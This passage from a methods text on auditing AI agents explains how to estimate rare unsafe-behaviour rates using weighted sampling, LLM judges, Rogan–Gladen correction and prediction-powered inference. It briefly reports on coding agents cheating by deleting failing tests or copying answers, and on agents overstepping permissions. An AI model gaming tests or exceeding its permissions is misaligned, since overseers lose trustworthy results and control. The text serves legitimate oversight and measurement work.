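Auditors also use such weights to study rare categories. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) oversampled rare categories of response for raters to judge, then weighted each category by its true share. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined packages of instructions and scripts that people add to agents. One website supplied 64.4 percent of the packages but only half of the sample, so the paper gave that website's packages a weight of 0.644/0.5, or 1.29.

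### The transcripts the judge did not flag

The company's estimate of 1.5 percent comes entirely from flagged transcripts, but most of the uncertainty comes from unflagged ones. The experts read 200 unflagged transcripts, each of which represents 47.5 runs, 19 times as many as a flagged one. If one of those 200 had been unsafe, the estimate would have been 2.0 percent.

If the experts read 200 unflagged runs and find none unsafe, the 95 percent upper bound on the unsafe rate among unflagged runs is 1.5 percent. About 140 of the 9,500 unflagged runs could then be unsafe, which would add 1.4 percentage points to the overall rate. Even if the experts knew that exactly 30 percent of flagged runs were unsafe, the upper bound for the whole population would be 2.9 percent. A simple random sample of 400 with six unsafe runs gives the same estimate of 1.5 percent and the same upper bound of 2.9 percent.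 Reading so many flagged transcripts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't lower the upper bound.

To allow for uncertainty in the flagged group as well, the experts can divide the 5 percent chance of error equally between the two groups. At most 36.9 percent of flagged runs and 1.8 percent of unflagged runs are then unsafe, or 3.6 percent overall, which is a slightly cautious bound. If they had read 100 flagged and 300 unflagged transcripts and found the same rates, the bound would have been 3.2 percent. To limit the unflagged group's contribution to half a percentage point, they would have to read about 550 unflagged transcripts and find none unsafe, which exceeds their whole budget.

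The normal approximation gives an interval of 1.25 to 1.75 percent. This interval includes no uncertainty about the unflagged group, because a group with no observed failures again gets a standard error of zero.

In their audit, Mohl and colleagues looked for tasks that failed to specify the required form of the answer, and people confirmed this fault in 20 of the transcripts they read. GPT-5.4, one of the judges, had flagged 14 of the 20, an apparent sensitivity of 70 percent. After weighting, the sensitivity was only 25 percent, with an interval from 13 to 51 percent, because each of the six confirmed faults in unflagged transcripts counted, on average, about seven times as much as one in a flagged transcript.

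If auditors never read the unflagged group, no reweighting can recover the cases in it, because those cases had no chance of being counted. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 runs in which a coding agent could cheat, for example by deleting a failing test. At first, their judge examined only runs that passed the visible tests or changed them. When they audited the rest, they found failed attempts to cheat, such as runs that copied in answers from the examples but still did not pass. Judging all runs of those kinds added 8,413 cases of cheating, about a quarter of the final total of 34,273.

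Cases on which a judge is undecided also need their own group. *Agent Skills in the Wild* reports that 26.1 percent of packages were vulnerable, without counting 1,203 packages with an uncertain verdict as vulnerable. People reviewed 50 of these and found that 22 were vulnerable and 19 were not, while experts disagreed on the other 9. Counting all the uncertain packages as vulnerable would raise the rate to 29.9 percent. If the 50 were typical, a weighted estimate that counts only the confirmed cases would be about 27.8 percent.

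### How far can oversampling go?

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of such a design in daily use. It describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing website, estimates the share of all views that goes to posts that break a given rule. Every day the system draws a sample of posts, and a language model labels them. The system had run for more than a year when the paper was written. The sampling method carries over to an audit of an AI agent, but the rates and gains do not, because the system measures content that users upload rather than the behavior of an AI system.

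Each post receives a weight

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

where C is the number of views that day and s is a risk score from a separate model. A post's chance of selection in a single draw is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The exponents ν and γ determine how strongly the design favors widely viewed and risky posts. With γ = 0 the risk score has no influence, and Pinterest uses ν = γ = 1. The small constant ε keeps every post's chance above zero, however harmless it looks. New posts without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median, so that they too can enter the sample.

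To estimate the share of views that went to violating posts, the system divides the weighted views of violating posts by the weighted views of all posts in the sample:

Σ (C_i × y_i/p_i) / Σ (C_i/p_i)

With the same number of labels, using the risk score raised the share of violating posts in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. The system also stores how many views each sampled post received in each country and part of the site, so one daily sample can supply separate estimates for them. The company could do the same for task types if it records the type and inclusion probability of every transcript.

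Very unequal weights can cancel the benefit. Dobi and colleagues track this with Kish's formula for the effective sample size,

(Σ a_i)² / Σ a_i²

where a_i is the weight of sampled item i in the estimate. If all weights are equal, the result is the actual sample size. For the company's 200 weights of 2.5 and 200 of 47.5, it is 221. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that the 400 readings were worth about 2,100 random ones. The difference is that Kish's formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the behavior. For overstepping, which the judge detects fairly well, the design is far better than random sampling. For some other failure that has nothing to do with the judge's flags, the same 400 readings are worth only 221 random ones.

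Dobi and colleagues tested how strongly a design should favor risky items by simulating 300,000 posts, about 0.5 percent of which broke the rule, and drawing samples of 10,000. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violating posts in the sample from 0.5 to 1.9 percent and made the confidence interval 46 percent narrower. At γ = 2 the interval narrowed by about another 15 percent, but the effective sample size fell to 8 percent of the number of labels. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled posts broke the rule, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few posts with very large weights dominated each estimate, leaving an effective sample size of about 100. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that finds enough violating posts.

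They also made the risk score progressively worse, as happens when content changes but the score isn't updated. The estimates stayed within 0.3 percent of the true rate, but the interval became up to 63 percent wider because the sample contained fewer violating posts. The effective sample size barely changed, since the weights were about as uneven as before. An auditor should therefore track the number of unsafe items found as well as the effective sample size. When Pinterest replaces its risk model, it runs the estimate with both the old and new scores and checks that the results agree.

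A nonzero chance for every item keeps the estimate unbiased, but it does not guarantee a useful upper bound. The simulation set ε at one in a million, so a post that the model scored near zero would almost never enter the sample. If the company copied that design, nearly every audit would miss a dangerous kind of run that scored very low, and when one did appear, its weight would make the estimate far too high. The company could instead draw 200 of its 400 transcripts at random from all 10,000 and use the judge's scores to choose the rest. Every run would then have at least a 2 percent chance of selection, and no transcript would represent more than 50 runs.

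Pinterest also uses a language model to label between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day in the configurations it describes, far more than its experts could label. The model's errors need a separate correction.

### What a targeted sample can show

Auditors often choose cases that look informative, without assigning selection probabilities. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at runs that hit an error or a length limit, tasks where repeated attempts scored very differently, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, which may mean the agent found a shortcut. This is a good way to discover what goes wrong, but the share of failures among these cases is not an estimate of the failure rate in the population.

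Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, used both a random and a targeted sample in one audit. Five small models answered harmful requests, many of them disguised with emojis, altered spelling or encoded text. An automated procedure, mostly a language model judge, sorted 10,500 responses into harmful, safe, not understood or unclear. A person then labeled 100 responses drawn at random and agreed with the automated label on 93. Maddula also selected 25 responses to the most heavily disguised prompts, all of which the judge had labeled safe or not understood. The person agreed with only 15 of these labels, or 60 percent.

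The 93 percent figure estimates agreement over the whole set, with an interval from 86 to 97 percent. The 60 percent figure is a sign that the judge has trouble telling a refusal from a misunderstanding when the prompt is hard to read, although with 25 cases the interval runs from 39 to 79 percent. Pooling the two samples gives 86 percent, which is not a sound estimate of agreement for either the whole set or the difficult part. To combine them properly, an auditor would need to know each response's chance of entering either sample.

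The judge's reported confidence was also high for every response that the person checked, including those on which the two disagreed. If Maddula had reserved the extra readings for low-confidence responses, none would have qualified. Knowing which prompts were hard was more useful than knowing the judge's reported confidence.

Auditors can sometimes work out what results from a targeted subset imply for the full set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 programming problems, out of the benchmark's 500, that the model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138, or about 82, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. At least 16.4 percent of the full benchmark is therefore flawed, and the share could be higher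 because the audit did not examine the other 362 problems.

In principle, the total share of flawed problems could be anywhere from 16.4 to 88.8 percent. A figure near the bottom is more plausible for the flaw that OpenAI mainly found, since a model can't consistently solve a problem whose tests reject most correct solutions. But tests can also be too weak and accept wrong solutions. Problems with that flaw would look easy, so they would tend to fall outside the audit. A random sample from the 362 unaudited problems would have narrowed the range considerably. If reviewers had read 60 of them and found no flaw of either kind, the upper bound for the whole benchmark would have been about 20 percent.

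*RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from people's long-running chats with AI systems, shows how to report both kinds of sample. The paper estimates how often answering a message requires remembering something from much earlier. It reports results separately for a sample drawn without regard to whether a message needed such a memory and a sample that favored messages likely to need one. In the first sample, 3.4 percent of messages needed such a memory. A check of 11,369 messages, nearly all of those available, found 3.7 percent. The paper calls the estimate from the first sample "the honest one" and uses the second sample because it contains enough cases to study.

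### Letting a model choose the next item

Auditors can use a model to choose which item to label next instead of fixing the sample beforehand. In *active testing*, a second model, the surrogate, predicts how likely the system is to fail on each item. The procedure converts these predictions into selection probabilities, draws an item at random according to them, and records the probability used. Auditors can then use the recorded probabilities to correct the estimated failure rate for unequal selection. If the procedure always picked the item with the highest predicted chance of failure, the other items would have no chance of selection, and auditors would need a different justification for any claim about the failure rate.

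Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, multiply the result for the item drawn at step m by

v_m = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1) × q_m) − 1]

and then take an ordinary average. N is the number of items available, M the number the auditor will label in total, and q_m the probability with which the procedure chose this item. At step m there are N − m + 1 items left, so if all are equally likely, v_m is 1. Suppose the company uses the method to pick 400 of its 10,000 transcripts. If the first one had ten times the average chance of selection, its weight is 0.14. If it had a tenth of the average chance, its weight is 9.6. Without these weights, the average is biased toward the items that the surrogate prefers.

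Berrada and colleagues tested the method mainly on tasks such as deciding whether a sentence is hateful or a film review is favorable. It typically reduced the squared error of the estimate by 25 to 50 percent. Random sampling would need between a third more and twice as many labels to achieve the same reduction. The surrogate could be much smaller than the model under test, and it worked well without retraining during the test.

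The method did badly when a large surrogate helped to test a large model on one set of film reviews, because some of the reviews were labeled wrongly. Of the 45 reviews on which the tested model seemed most badly mistaken, 75 percent had an incorrect label, and the problem disappeared once the researchers removed the doubtful reviews. The two large models probably agreed on these reviews, so the surrogate gave them a low chance of selection. Any that were sampled anyway therefore got a large weight, which multiplied a large apparent error that came from the wrong label.

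Liu and colleagues found a related weakness when models write free text rather than choose from a few categories. Versions of Berrada's method did no better than random sampling, because the surrogate was often confident about questions on which the tested model was not, and those questions received extreme weights. Liu and colleagues instead had a smaller model answer each question ten times, grouped questions into strata by how much the answers varied, and used the same answers to approximate Neyman allocation. On four sets of exam-style questions, this matched the precision of random sampling with 15 to 28 percent fewer labels, for instance 144 instead of 200. In one comparison, grouping alone reduced the squared error by about 9 percent, and adding the approximate Neyman allocation brought the reduction to 16 percent, close to the 17 percent possible with perfect knowledge of each group's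 variability.

These are ordinary errors on questions with known answers. For a rare safety failure, the gain depends on whether some model can predict where it occurs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) shows how large the gain can be when failures cluster in particular kinds of input. Its method uses a small number of runs to find where a model tends to fail, then samples more inputs of that kind and reweights the results. For models that fail on between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of inputs, the standard error was about 1 percent of the estimated rate.

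A team that wants examples of failures to fix should choose a different sampling design from one that wants to report a failure rate, because finding more failures does not by itself make the estimate better. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) compared seven sampling designs on DistilBERT, a small language model that labeled film reviews as positive or negative and got about a tenth of them wrong. With 200 labels, random sampling found between 16 and 23 errors on average, while a design that favored uncertain cases found between 68 and 85. Yet random sampling was among the best designs for estimating the error rate. The paper's version of stratified sampling found at least 70 errors but gave the least accurate estimates.

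Heavy weights also make individual labels matter more. A single unflagged transcript labeled unsafe moves the company's estimate by almost half a percentage point, so the company should get a second opinion on each one. Pinterest's experts similarly re-examine the violating posts that most influenced its estimate when that estimate rises suspiciously. But if the company's experts recheck only unsafe labels, their corrections can only lower the estimate, so they should also reread a random selection of the unflagged transcripts they labeled safe.

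## How can many automated judgements be combined with a few careful ones?

So far the company has used the judge only to choose which transcripts to read. It can also use the judge's labels on all 10,000 runs to estimate the unsafe rate, if it knows how often the judge is wrong.

Let p be the true unsafe rate, s the judge's sensitivity and f its false positive rate. The judge flags a share s of the unsafe runs and a share f of the safe ones, so the rate it reports is

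r = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (r − f)/(s − f)

This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, named after two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests.

When the behavior is rare, false positives matter far more than misses. Dobi and colleagues give an example in which the true rate and the false positive rate are both 0.1 percent. With a sensitivity of 90 percent, the judge's reported rate is 0.19 percent, nearly double the true rate. With a sensitivity of 50 percent, it would still be 0.15 percent, because the false positives come from the other 99.9 percent of items. Pinterest therefore tunes its labeling instructions mainly to avoid false positives. It publishes the uncorrected rate while false positives are negligible, and applies the correction once the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the reported rate.

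Suppose the company's judge flags 2.5 percent of runs and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.02. The corrected rate of unsafe runs is (0.025 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 0.57 percent. Of the 250 flagged runs, about 51 are unsafe and 199 are false alarms, and the judge misses about six more unsafe runs.

This judge's labels match the truth on 98 percent of runs, yet they give a rate more than four times the true one. A judge that never flagged anything would match even more often, on 99.4 percent of runs. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against using raw judge labels just because agreement is high. In one simulated comparison with yes-or-no labels, a judge whose agreement was in the range usually called "almost perfect" still produced false findings about 37 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent.

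The correction itself is fragile. If the false positive rate is really 0.025, the corrected rate falls to zero, and if it is 0.0175, the corrected rate rises to 0.85 percent. To know f to within 0.25 percentage points, the company would need

1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.0025² ≈ 12,000

items known to be safe, which is more than it has. From about 400 safe items, the margin on f is 1.4 points, more than twice the corrected unsafe rate.

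### Subtracting the judge's average error

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced under that name in 2023, does not estimate sensitivity and false positive rate separately. It starts from the judge's average over all the runs, here 2.5 percent. The experts then read a random sample of 400. Suppose they find three unsafe runs (0.75 percent), while the judge has flagged 12 of the same 400 (3.0 percent). In this sample the judge's rate is 2.25 points too high on average. Subtracting that error from 2.5 percent leaves an estimate of 0.25 percent. In symbols, with N judge labels and n careful ones, the estimate is

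(1/N) × Σ judge label − (1/n) × Σ (judge label − careful label)

The first sum covers all the runs, and the second covers only those the experts have read. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the judge's average error in a random sample is the same as its average error across all the runs, apart from chance. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that survey statisticians already knew this method as the difference estimator.

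The same calculation can start from the experts' own rate: 0.75 + (2.5 − 3.0) = 0.25. The judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of the population, which suggests that the sample happened to contain too many unsafe runs, so the estimate moves down. But most of this judge's flags are false alarms, and moving by the full half point is an overreaction. A later version, called PPI++, therefore multiplies the adjustment by a weight λ:

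careful rate + λ × (judge's rate in the population − judge's rate in the sample)

With λ = 0 the auditor ignores the judge, and with λ = 1 the auditor uses the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the best weight, λ, for yes-or-no labels. When judge labels are plentiful, λ is the unsafe share among flagged items minus the unsafe share among unflagged ones. For the company, this is about 20 percent minus 0.06 percent, or about 0.2, and the estimate becomes 0.65 percent.

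They also show that in large samples the method with this weight is as precise as any standard estimator can be, and so is the stratified estimate from the last section, even if the sample was drawn without strata. If the runs are grouped by whether the judge flagged them, the company's stratified estimate is 3/12 × 2.5 percent, or 0.63 percent, because all three unsafe runs in the sample were among the 12 flagged ones.

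### When do the judge's labels help?

The variance of an estimate from n careful labels alone is p(1 − p)/n. For prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 it is

r(1 − r)/N + [f(1 − p) + (1 − s)p − (r − p)²]/n

and for the Rogan–Gladen correction it is approximately

[r(1 − r)/N + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + p² s(1 − s)/n₁] / (s − f)²

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe items among the careful labels. The first term in each formula reflects chance in the judge's own average, and it drops out when the judge has labeled the entire population. The following table gives the standard errors, in percentage points, for 400 random careful labels and the company's judge at three true rates.

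| Method | True rate 0.57% | True rate 5% | True rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful labels alone | 0.38 | 1.09 | 2.00 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.04 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ known | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

When the true rate is 20 percent, any of the corrections roughly halves the error. When it is 0.57 percent, the company would do better to ignore the judge than to use it at full weight (λ = 1). As a rough rule, prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 helps only if the judge's mistakes are rarer than the behavior, and this judge is wrong about 2 percent of runs.

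In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) work out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats careful labels alone, assuming unlimited judge labels. By their condition, a judge that is right on 95 percent of both safe and unsafe items helps only if the true rate is between about 6 and 94 percent. A judge that is right on 99 percent of both helps only if the rate is above about 1 percent. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers, was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

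Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen. They also used Chatbot Arena data, with human labels for 10 percent of the comparisons, or about 41 to 49 per pair of models. Their 90 percent intervals for how often people preferred one model had an average width of 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen, 0.35 to 0.44 with λ = 1, and 0.27 to 0.30 with a tuned λ. But the ordinary formula gives a width of only 0.23 to 0.26 from the human labels alone, so these weak judges did not improve precision. For some pairs, intervals from the uncorrected judge never contained the true value.

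Arawjo expresses the value of a judge as the number of careful labels that would give the same precision without it:

n / [1 − R²(1 − n/N)]

R² is the squared correlation between judge labels and careful labels. Arawjo recommends an R² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. The company's judge has an R² of only 0.18 despite its good error rates, so combining its labels with 400 careful ones gives, at best, the precision of about 483 careful labels. For a behavior with a true rate of 20 percent, the same judge would have an R² of 0.79. To reach 0.4 at the rate of 0.57 percent, its false positive rate would have to fall from 2 to about 0.6 percent.

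*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* uses an equivalent formula to plan a study. If the judge has an R² of 0.7, 65 careful labels and 2,000 judge labels give the same precision as 200 careful labels alone. Adding more judge labels hardly helps, because that precision always requires at least 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60 careful labels. With the company's judge, the minimum would be 164.

### Which items should get careful labels?

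A random sample of 400 transcripts would include only about ten that the judge has flagged. Neyman allocation, from the last section, would assign about 120 readings to flagged transcripts and 280 to unflagged ones. This reduces the standard error to about 0.15 points, less than half the lowest standard error possible with the random sample.

Once flagged transcripts have a higher chance of selection, the correction has to allow for it. Let g be the predicted chance that an item is unsafe, given the judge's label, y the careful label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) and π the item's inclusion probability. The estimate becomes

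(1/N) × [Σ g + Σ (y − g)/π]

with the first sum over all items and the second over those with careful labels. Statisticians call this *augmented inverse-probability weighting*. It stays unbiased even if the predictions are poor, provided that the prediction for an item never uses that item's own careful label.

Without the weights, the judge's false positive rate would appear to be 25 percent instead of 2 percent, because the judge flagged about 95 of the roughly 375 safe runs in such a sample.

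Dividing careful labels badly between groups can greatly increase the number needed, even when the behavior is common. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* considers 1,000 items in two equal groups, where the judge's R² is 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. To match the precision of 200 careful labels without the judge, an audit needs 94 if it divides them optimally, but 195 if it puts 150 of them in the group with the higher R².

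For the Rogan–Gladen correction, Lee and colleagues instead divide the careful labels by their true value. They recommend about

(1/r − 1) × √[f/(1 − s)]

safe items for every unsafe one, which is 17 for the company. The variance formula above puts the optimum nearer 80, since their approximation uses the judge's rate in place of the much lower true rate, but the loss of precision is small. Either way, nearly all the labels should go to safe items, because the uncertainty about f dominates. Auditors don't know which items are safe until they have read them, so in practice they have to divide the readings by the judge's label.

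### Too few careful labels

The best λ is usually unknown, and estimating it uses up some of the information in the careful labels. Mani and colleagues question whether a sample too small to estimate the rate can be large enough to assess the judge. For normally distributed measurements, they show that a tuned λ helps only if the correlation between the judge's labels and the careful labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.24 with 20 careful labels and 0.05 with 400. If the judge's labels are pure noise, tuning always makes the estimate worse than using the careful labels alone, though only slightly in a large sample.

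The company's judge has a correlation of 0.42, which may be too low to help with only 400 careful labels. Safe-or-unsafe labels for a rare behavior are far from normally distributed, and 400 random transcripts contain only two or three unsafe runs for estimating λ. Mani and colleagues give an exact variance formula for any kind of label, for a version of the method that estimates λ on one half of the careful labels and applies it to the other half. With the company's numbers, the variance at 400 labels is about 3 percent higher than for careful labels alone, and the judge starts to help only at about 460. The company can avoid this increase in variance by taking λ from an earlier audit. Any fixed value between 0 and about 0.4 would give a lower variance than careful labels alone.

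Using the same labels to choose λ and to calculate the estimate also makes the usual interval always narrower than the one from careful labels alone, even when the estimate is less precise. In an experiment with protein data, where the predictions correlated 0.81 with the truth, these intervals contained the true value only 87 percent of the time with 20 labels.

At a true rate of 0.57 percent, a random sample of 400 transcripts has about a 10 percent chance of containing no unsafe runs. The tuned estimate and its standard error are then both zero, and the company should report the zero-failure bound of 0.75 percent instead. If the sample contains two unsafe runs and the judge flagged both, the judge's estimated sensitivity is 100 percent, but the exact 95 percent interval runs from 16 to 100 percent. Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 careful labels and recommends at least 30, which can be enough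 for common outcomes, but for this behavior 30 random transcripts would have only a 16 percent chance of including an unsafe run.

Perfect agreement between the judge and the experts is also misleading, because the formula then sets the judge's error rate to zero. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the careful labels, one false alarm and one miss. The company could also apply the zero-failure bound to disagreements. If the judge and the experts agree on all 400 random transcripts, the bound on their disagreement would be 0.75 percent of all runs, which puts the true rate within 0.75 points of the judge's.

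In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a little bias to get a steadier estimate. They estimate the failure rate together with the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate, but keep those last two within ranges that the careful labels make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent, and by up to about 30 percent when they also grouped items by the judge's confidence. But the ranges come from the same few careful labels, so they will be wide whenever the sample contains hardly any unsafe items.

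### When the judge's errors change

Whether the company can measure its judge's errors once and reuse them for the next version of the agent depends on what has changed. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge's average error is the same in the *calibration set*, the items with careful labels, as in the population, and this average depends on the share of items that are unsafe. Suppose the company uses an old calibration set that it deliberately made half unsafe. If the judge misses 10 percent of the unsafe items and flags 2 percent of the safe ones, its unsafe rate for that set is 4 percentage points too low. Adding 4 points to the judge's rate of 2.5 percent in the population gives 6.5 percent, more than ten times the true rate.

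The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 0.57 percent, because it uses only s and f, which don't depend on the mix. Lee and colleagues favor it for this reason, although it is less precise. When they simulated a true rate of 50 percent and varied the rate in the calibration set from 25 to 75 percent, Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased but prediction-powered inference did not. This is compatible with the result of Chen and colleagues, who assume that the careful labels are a random sample of the population. An auditor who can draw such a sample has no reason to prefer Rogan–Gladen.

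But Rogan–Gladen fails too if the judge's sensitivity or false positive rate changes. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the resulting bias. If s and f come from the calibration set, and the judge's real values on the new agent's runs are s* and f*, the corrected rate is off by

[p(s* − s) + (1 − p)(f* − f)] / (s − f)

Suppose the new agent writes longer transcripts, and the judge's false positive rate on them is 3 percent instead of 2. The corrected rate is then 1.1 points too high, so a true rate of 0.57 percent appears as 1.7 percent.

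Such changes are likely with agents because a judge reads whole runs, and different agents produce different kinds of run. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three judges that decided whether web agents had completed their tasks. On the shortest third of the runs, the judges recognized 84 to 88 percent of the successes. On the longest third, they recognized 18 to 48 percent. Length may not be the cause, since long runs can differ in other ways.

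Ameur and colleagues then simulated four agents and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction using the judge's exact average error rates on the calibration runs. The corrected estimates of the agents' success rates were still off by up to 24.5 percentage points. Their 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 1.6 percent of the time, and the estimates never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 repetitions.

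In another simulation, labeling a random sample of the new agent's own runs gave a smaller error than measuring the judge's errors separately for each kind of run. People labeled 12 percent of the new agent's runs, and the estimate combined their labels with the judge's by augmented inverse-probability weighting. The error was between 1.8 and 2.0 percentage points. The other method divided runs into 48 kinds by length, task family and use of tools. With 600 calibration labels, its mean error was 18.8 percentage points, because only about a fifth of the new agent's runs belonged to kinds with enough labels. With 4,800 labels, its mean error was 7.7 percentage points.

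This strongly supports drawing the careful labels from the population the claim is about. The error sizes come from simulation, though, and Ameur and colleagues say that tests on real agents with live judges are still needed. They also don't report how many runs the 12 percent amounted to, so the comparison doesn't show which method needs fewer labels. For the company, 12 percent would be 1,200 transcripts, three times what its experts have time to read.

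If an auditor cannot get new careful labels, they can report a range. In one example, a fifth of an agent's runs were of a kind missing from the calibration set. The overall success rate would be 44.5 percent if all of these runs had failed and 64.5 percent if all had succeeded. The true rate, 52.5 percent, was within this range, but extrapolating from short runs gave 43.1 percent, which was outside it.

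Comparisons between models are even more vulnerable. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured s − f for two judges grading two models' answers to biology questions. One judge scored 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's answers, hardly better than guessing, and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's. The other scored 0.18 and 0.53. On these questions, a correction that used the same error rates for both models could give high confidence that the less accurate model was the better one. Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for each model, with an interval for the difference. An interval that excludes zero is a reason not to share the calibration, but one that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe. This check requires careful labels for every model, so sharing the calibration saves much less labelling.

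Replacing the judge also makes the old error rates useless. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared judges of different sizes and releases on fixed sets of responses. Among the steps between neighboring versions, only the move from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to one with 4 billion brought a robust improvement. Even adjusting the judge's prompt after looking at its mistakes on the calibration set is a problem, because the judge will then do better on that set than elsewhere. Arawjo therefore recommends tuning the judge on separate items.

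Yang and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over repeated calls to the same judge adds little when the errors are correlated. Voting can also lower accuracy when the calls are independent. If the judge is right 40 percent of the time on some kind of transcript, a majority of three independent calls is right 35 percent of the time.

### When the careful readers disagree

All of these methods use the careful labels to correct the judge, so any errors in those labels carry over into the estimate, following the same equation as the judge's errors. Suppose an expert recognizes 95 percent of unsafe runs and mistakenly labels 0.5 percent of safe runs unsafe. If the true rate is 0.57 percent, the expert will label about 1.04 percent of runs unsafe, and reading more transcripts will bring the estimate closer to 1.04 percent, not to the true rate. Two such experts who make their mistakes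 independently would disagree on only about four transcripts in 400, so even a small amount of disagreement deserves attention when the behavior is rare.

Real disagreement is often greater. *CheckerBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write programs that find faults in code. To validate its judge, three people independently labeled 600 items without seeing the judge's labels. They disagreed with one another on 57 items, and the judge disagreed with their majority on 44. The judge gave 334 positive labels and the majority gave 332, so its two kinds of error almost canceled out, because positive and negative items were about equally common. If only 1 percent of items were truly positive, a judge with the same error rates would label about 9 percent positive.

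A majority vote removes many of the mistakes that individual reviewers make. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues compared single human reviews with majority votes of three, using policy specialists' verdicts as the correct answers. In two policy areas, the majority votes had false positive rates 1.9 and 1.3 percentage points lower and caught about 3 percentage points more of the violations. But if experts read every transcript three times, the company could cover only 133 transcripts. It could instead use the selective second readings described in the last section and bring in a third expert when the first two disagree. A vote does not help when all the experts misread the rule in the same way.

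Some disagreement isn't error, because the rule leaves a case open. Lee and colleagues assume that readers agree or that a fixed procedure settles their differences. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) instead uses sentence pairs that were each labeled by 100 people, and takes the share who chose each answer as the human reference. An audit could likewise give a transcript the value 0.4 if 40 percent of experts would call it unsafe. Prediction-powered inference works unchanged with such fractions, but the Rogan–Gladen formula needs every item to be either safe or unsafe.

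The choice between majority voting and averaging can matter more than the sampling error. Suppose 200 of the company's 10,000 runs are borderline cases of this kind, for example because a user's instruction could be read as permission to delete a folder. These runs add nothing to the unsafe rate under majority voting, but they add 0.8 percentage points if the company averages the experts' opinions, which is more than the original rate of 0.57 percent. The majority rate is the share of runs that most experts would call unsafe, and the average is the chance that a random expert would call a random run unsafe. The company should choose between them before the experts start reading, and publish both the result and how often the experts disagreed.

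## How do checks on single items add up to a claim about all of them?

A corrected unsafe rate measures how often the company's agent oversteps, but not how often it holds back for a reason that would also apply to other tasks. To learn that, the company has to combine the verdicts of its process checks.

The quantity it needs is the *supported share*: among items with a safe outcome, the share for which a conclusive process check would support the intended reason. The auditors should write that reason down before they start (here, the permission rule), because afterwards they could find an acceptable reason for almost any safe run. If u is the unsafe rate and q is the supported share, the population has three parts:

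- unsafe: u
- safe but unsupported: (1 − u) × (1 − q)
- safe and supported: (1 − u) × q

Two systems with the same u can differ greatly in q. Tang and colleagues found two phone agents to be about equally harmless, but Gemini 3.1 Pro took the safe action in 69 percent of its harmless moments and AutoGLM 9B in only 21 percent.

### Inconclusive checks

Suppose the experts run process checks on 400 runs, drawn at random from those with safe outcomes. They find the intended reason supported in 300 runs and contradicted in 20, and the other 80 checks are inconclusive. Better checks might support the intended reason in all 80 of those runs or in none, so the supported share of this sample is between 75 percent (300/400) and 95 percent (380/400). If 4 percent of all the company's runs are unsafe, the population divides as follows, in percent.

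| Part of the population | If none of the 80 is supported | If all of the 80 are supported |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Safe but unsupported | 24.0 | 4.8 |
| Safe and supported | 72.0 | 91.2 |

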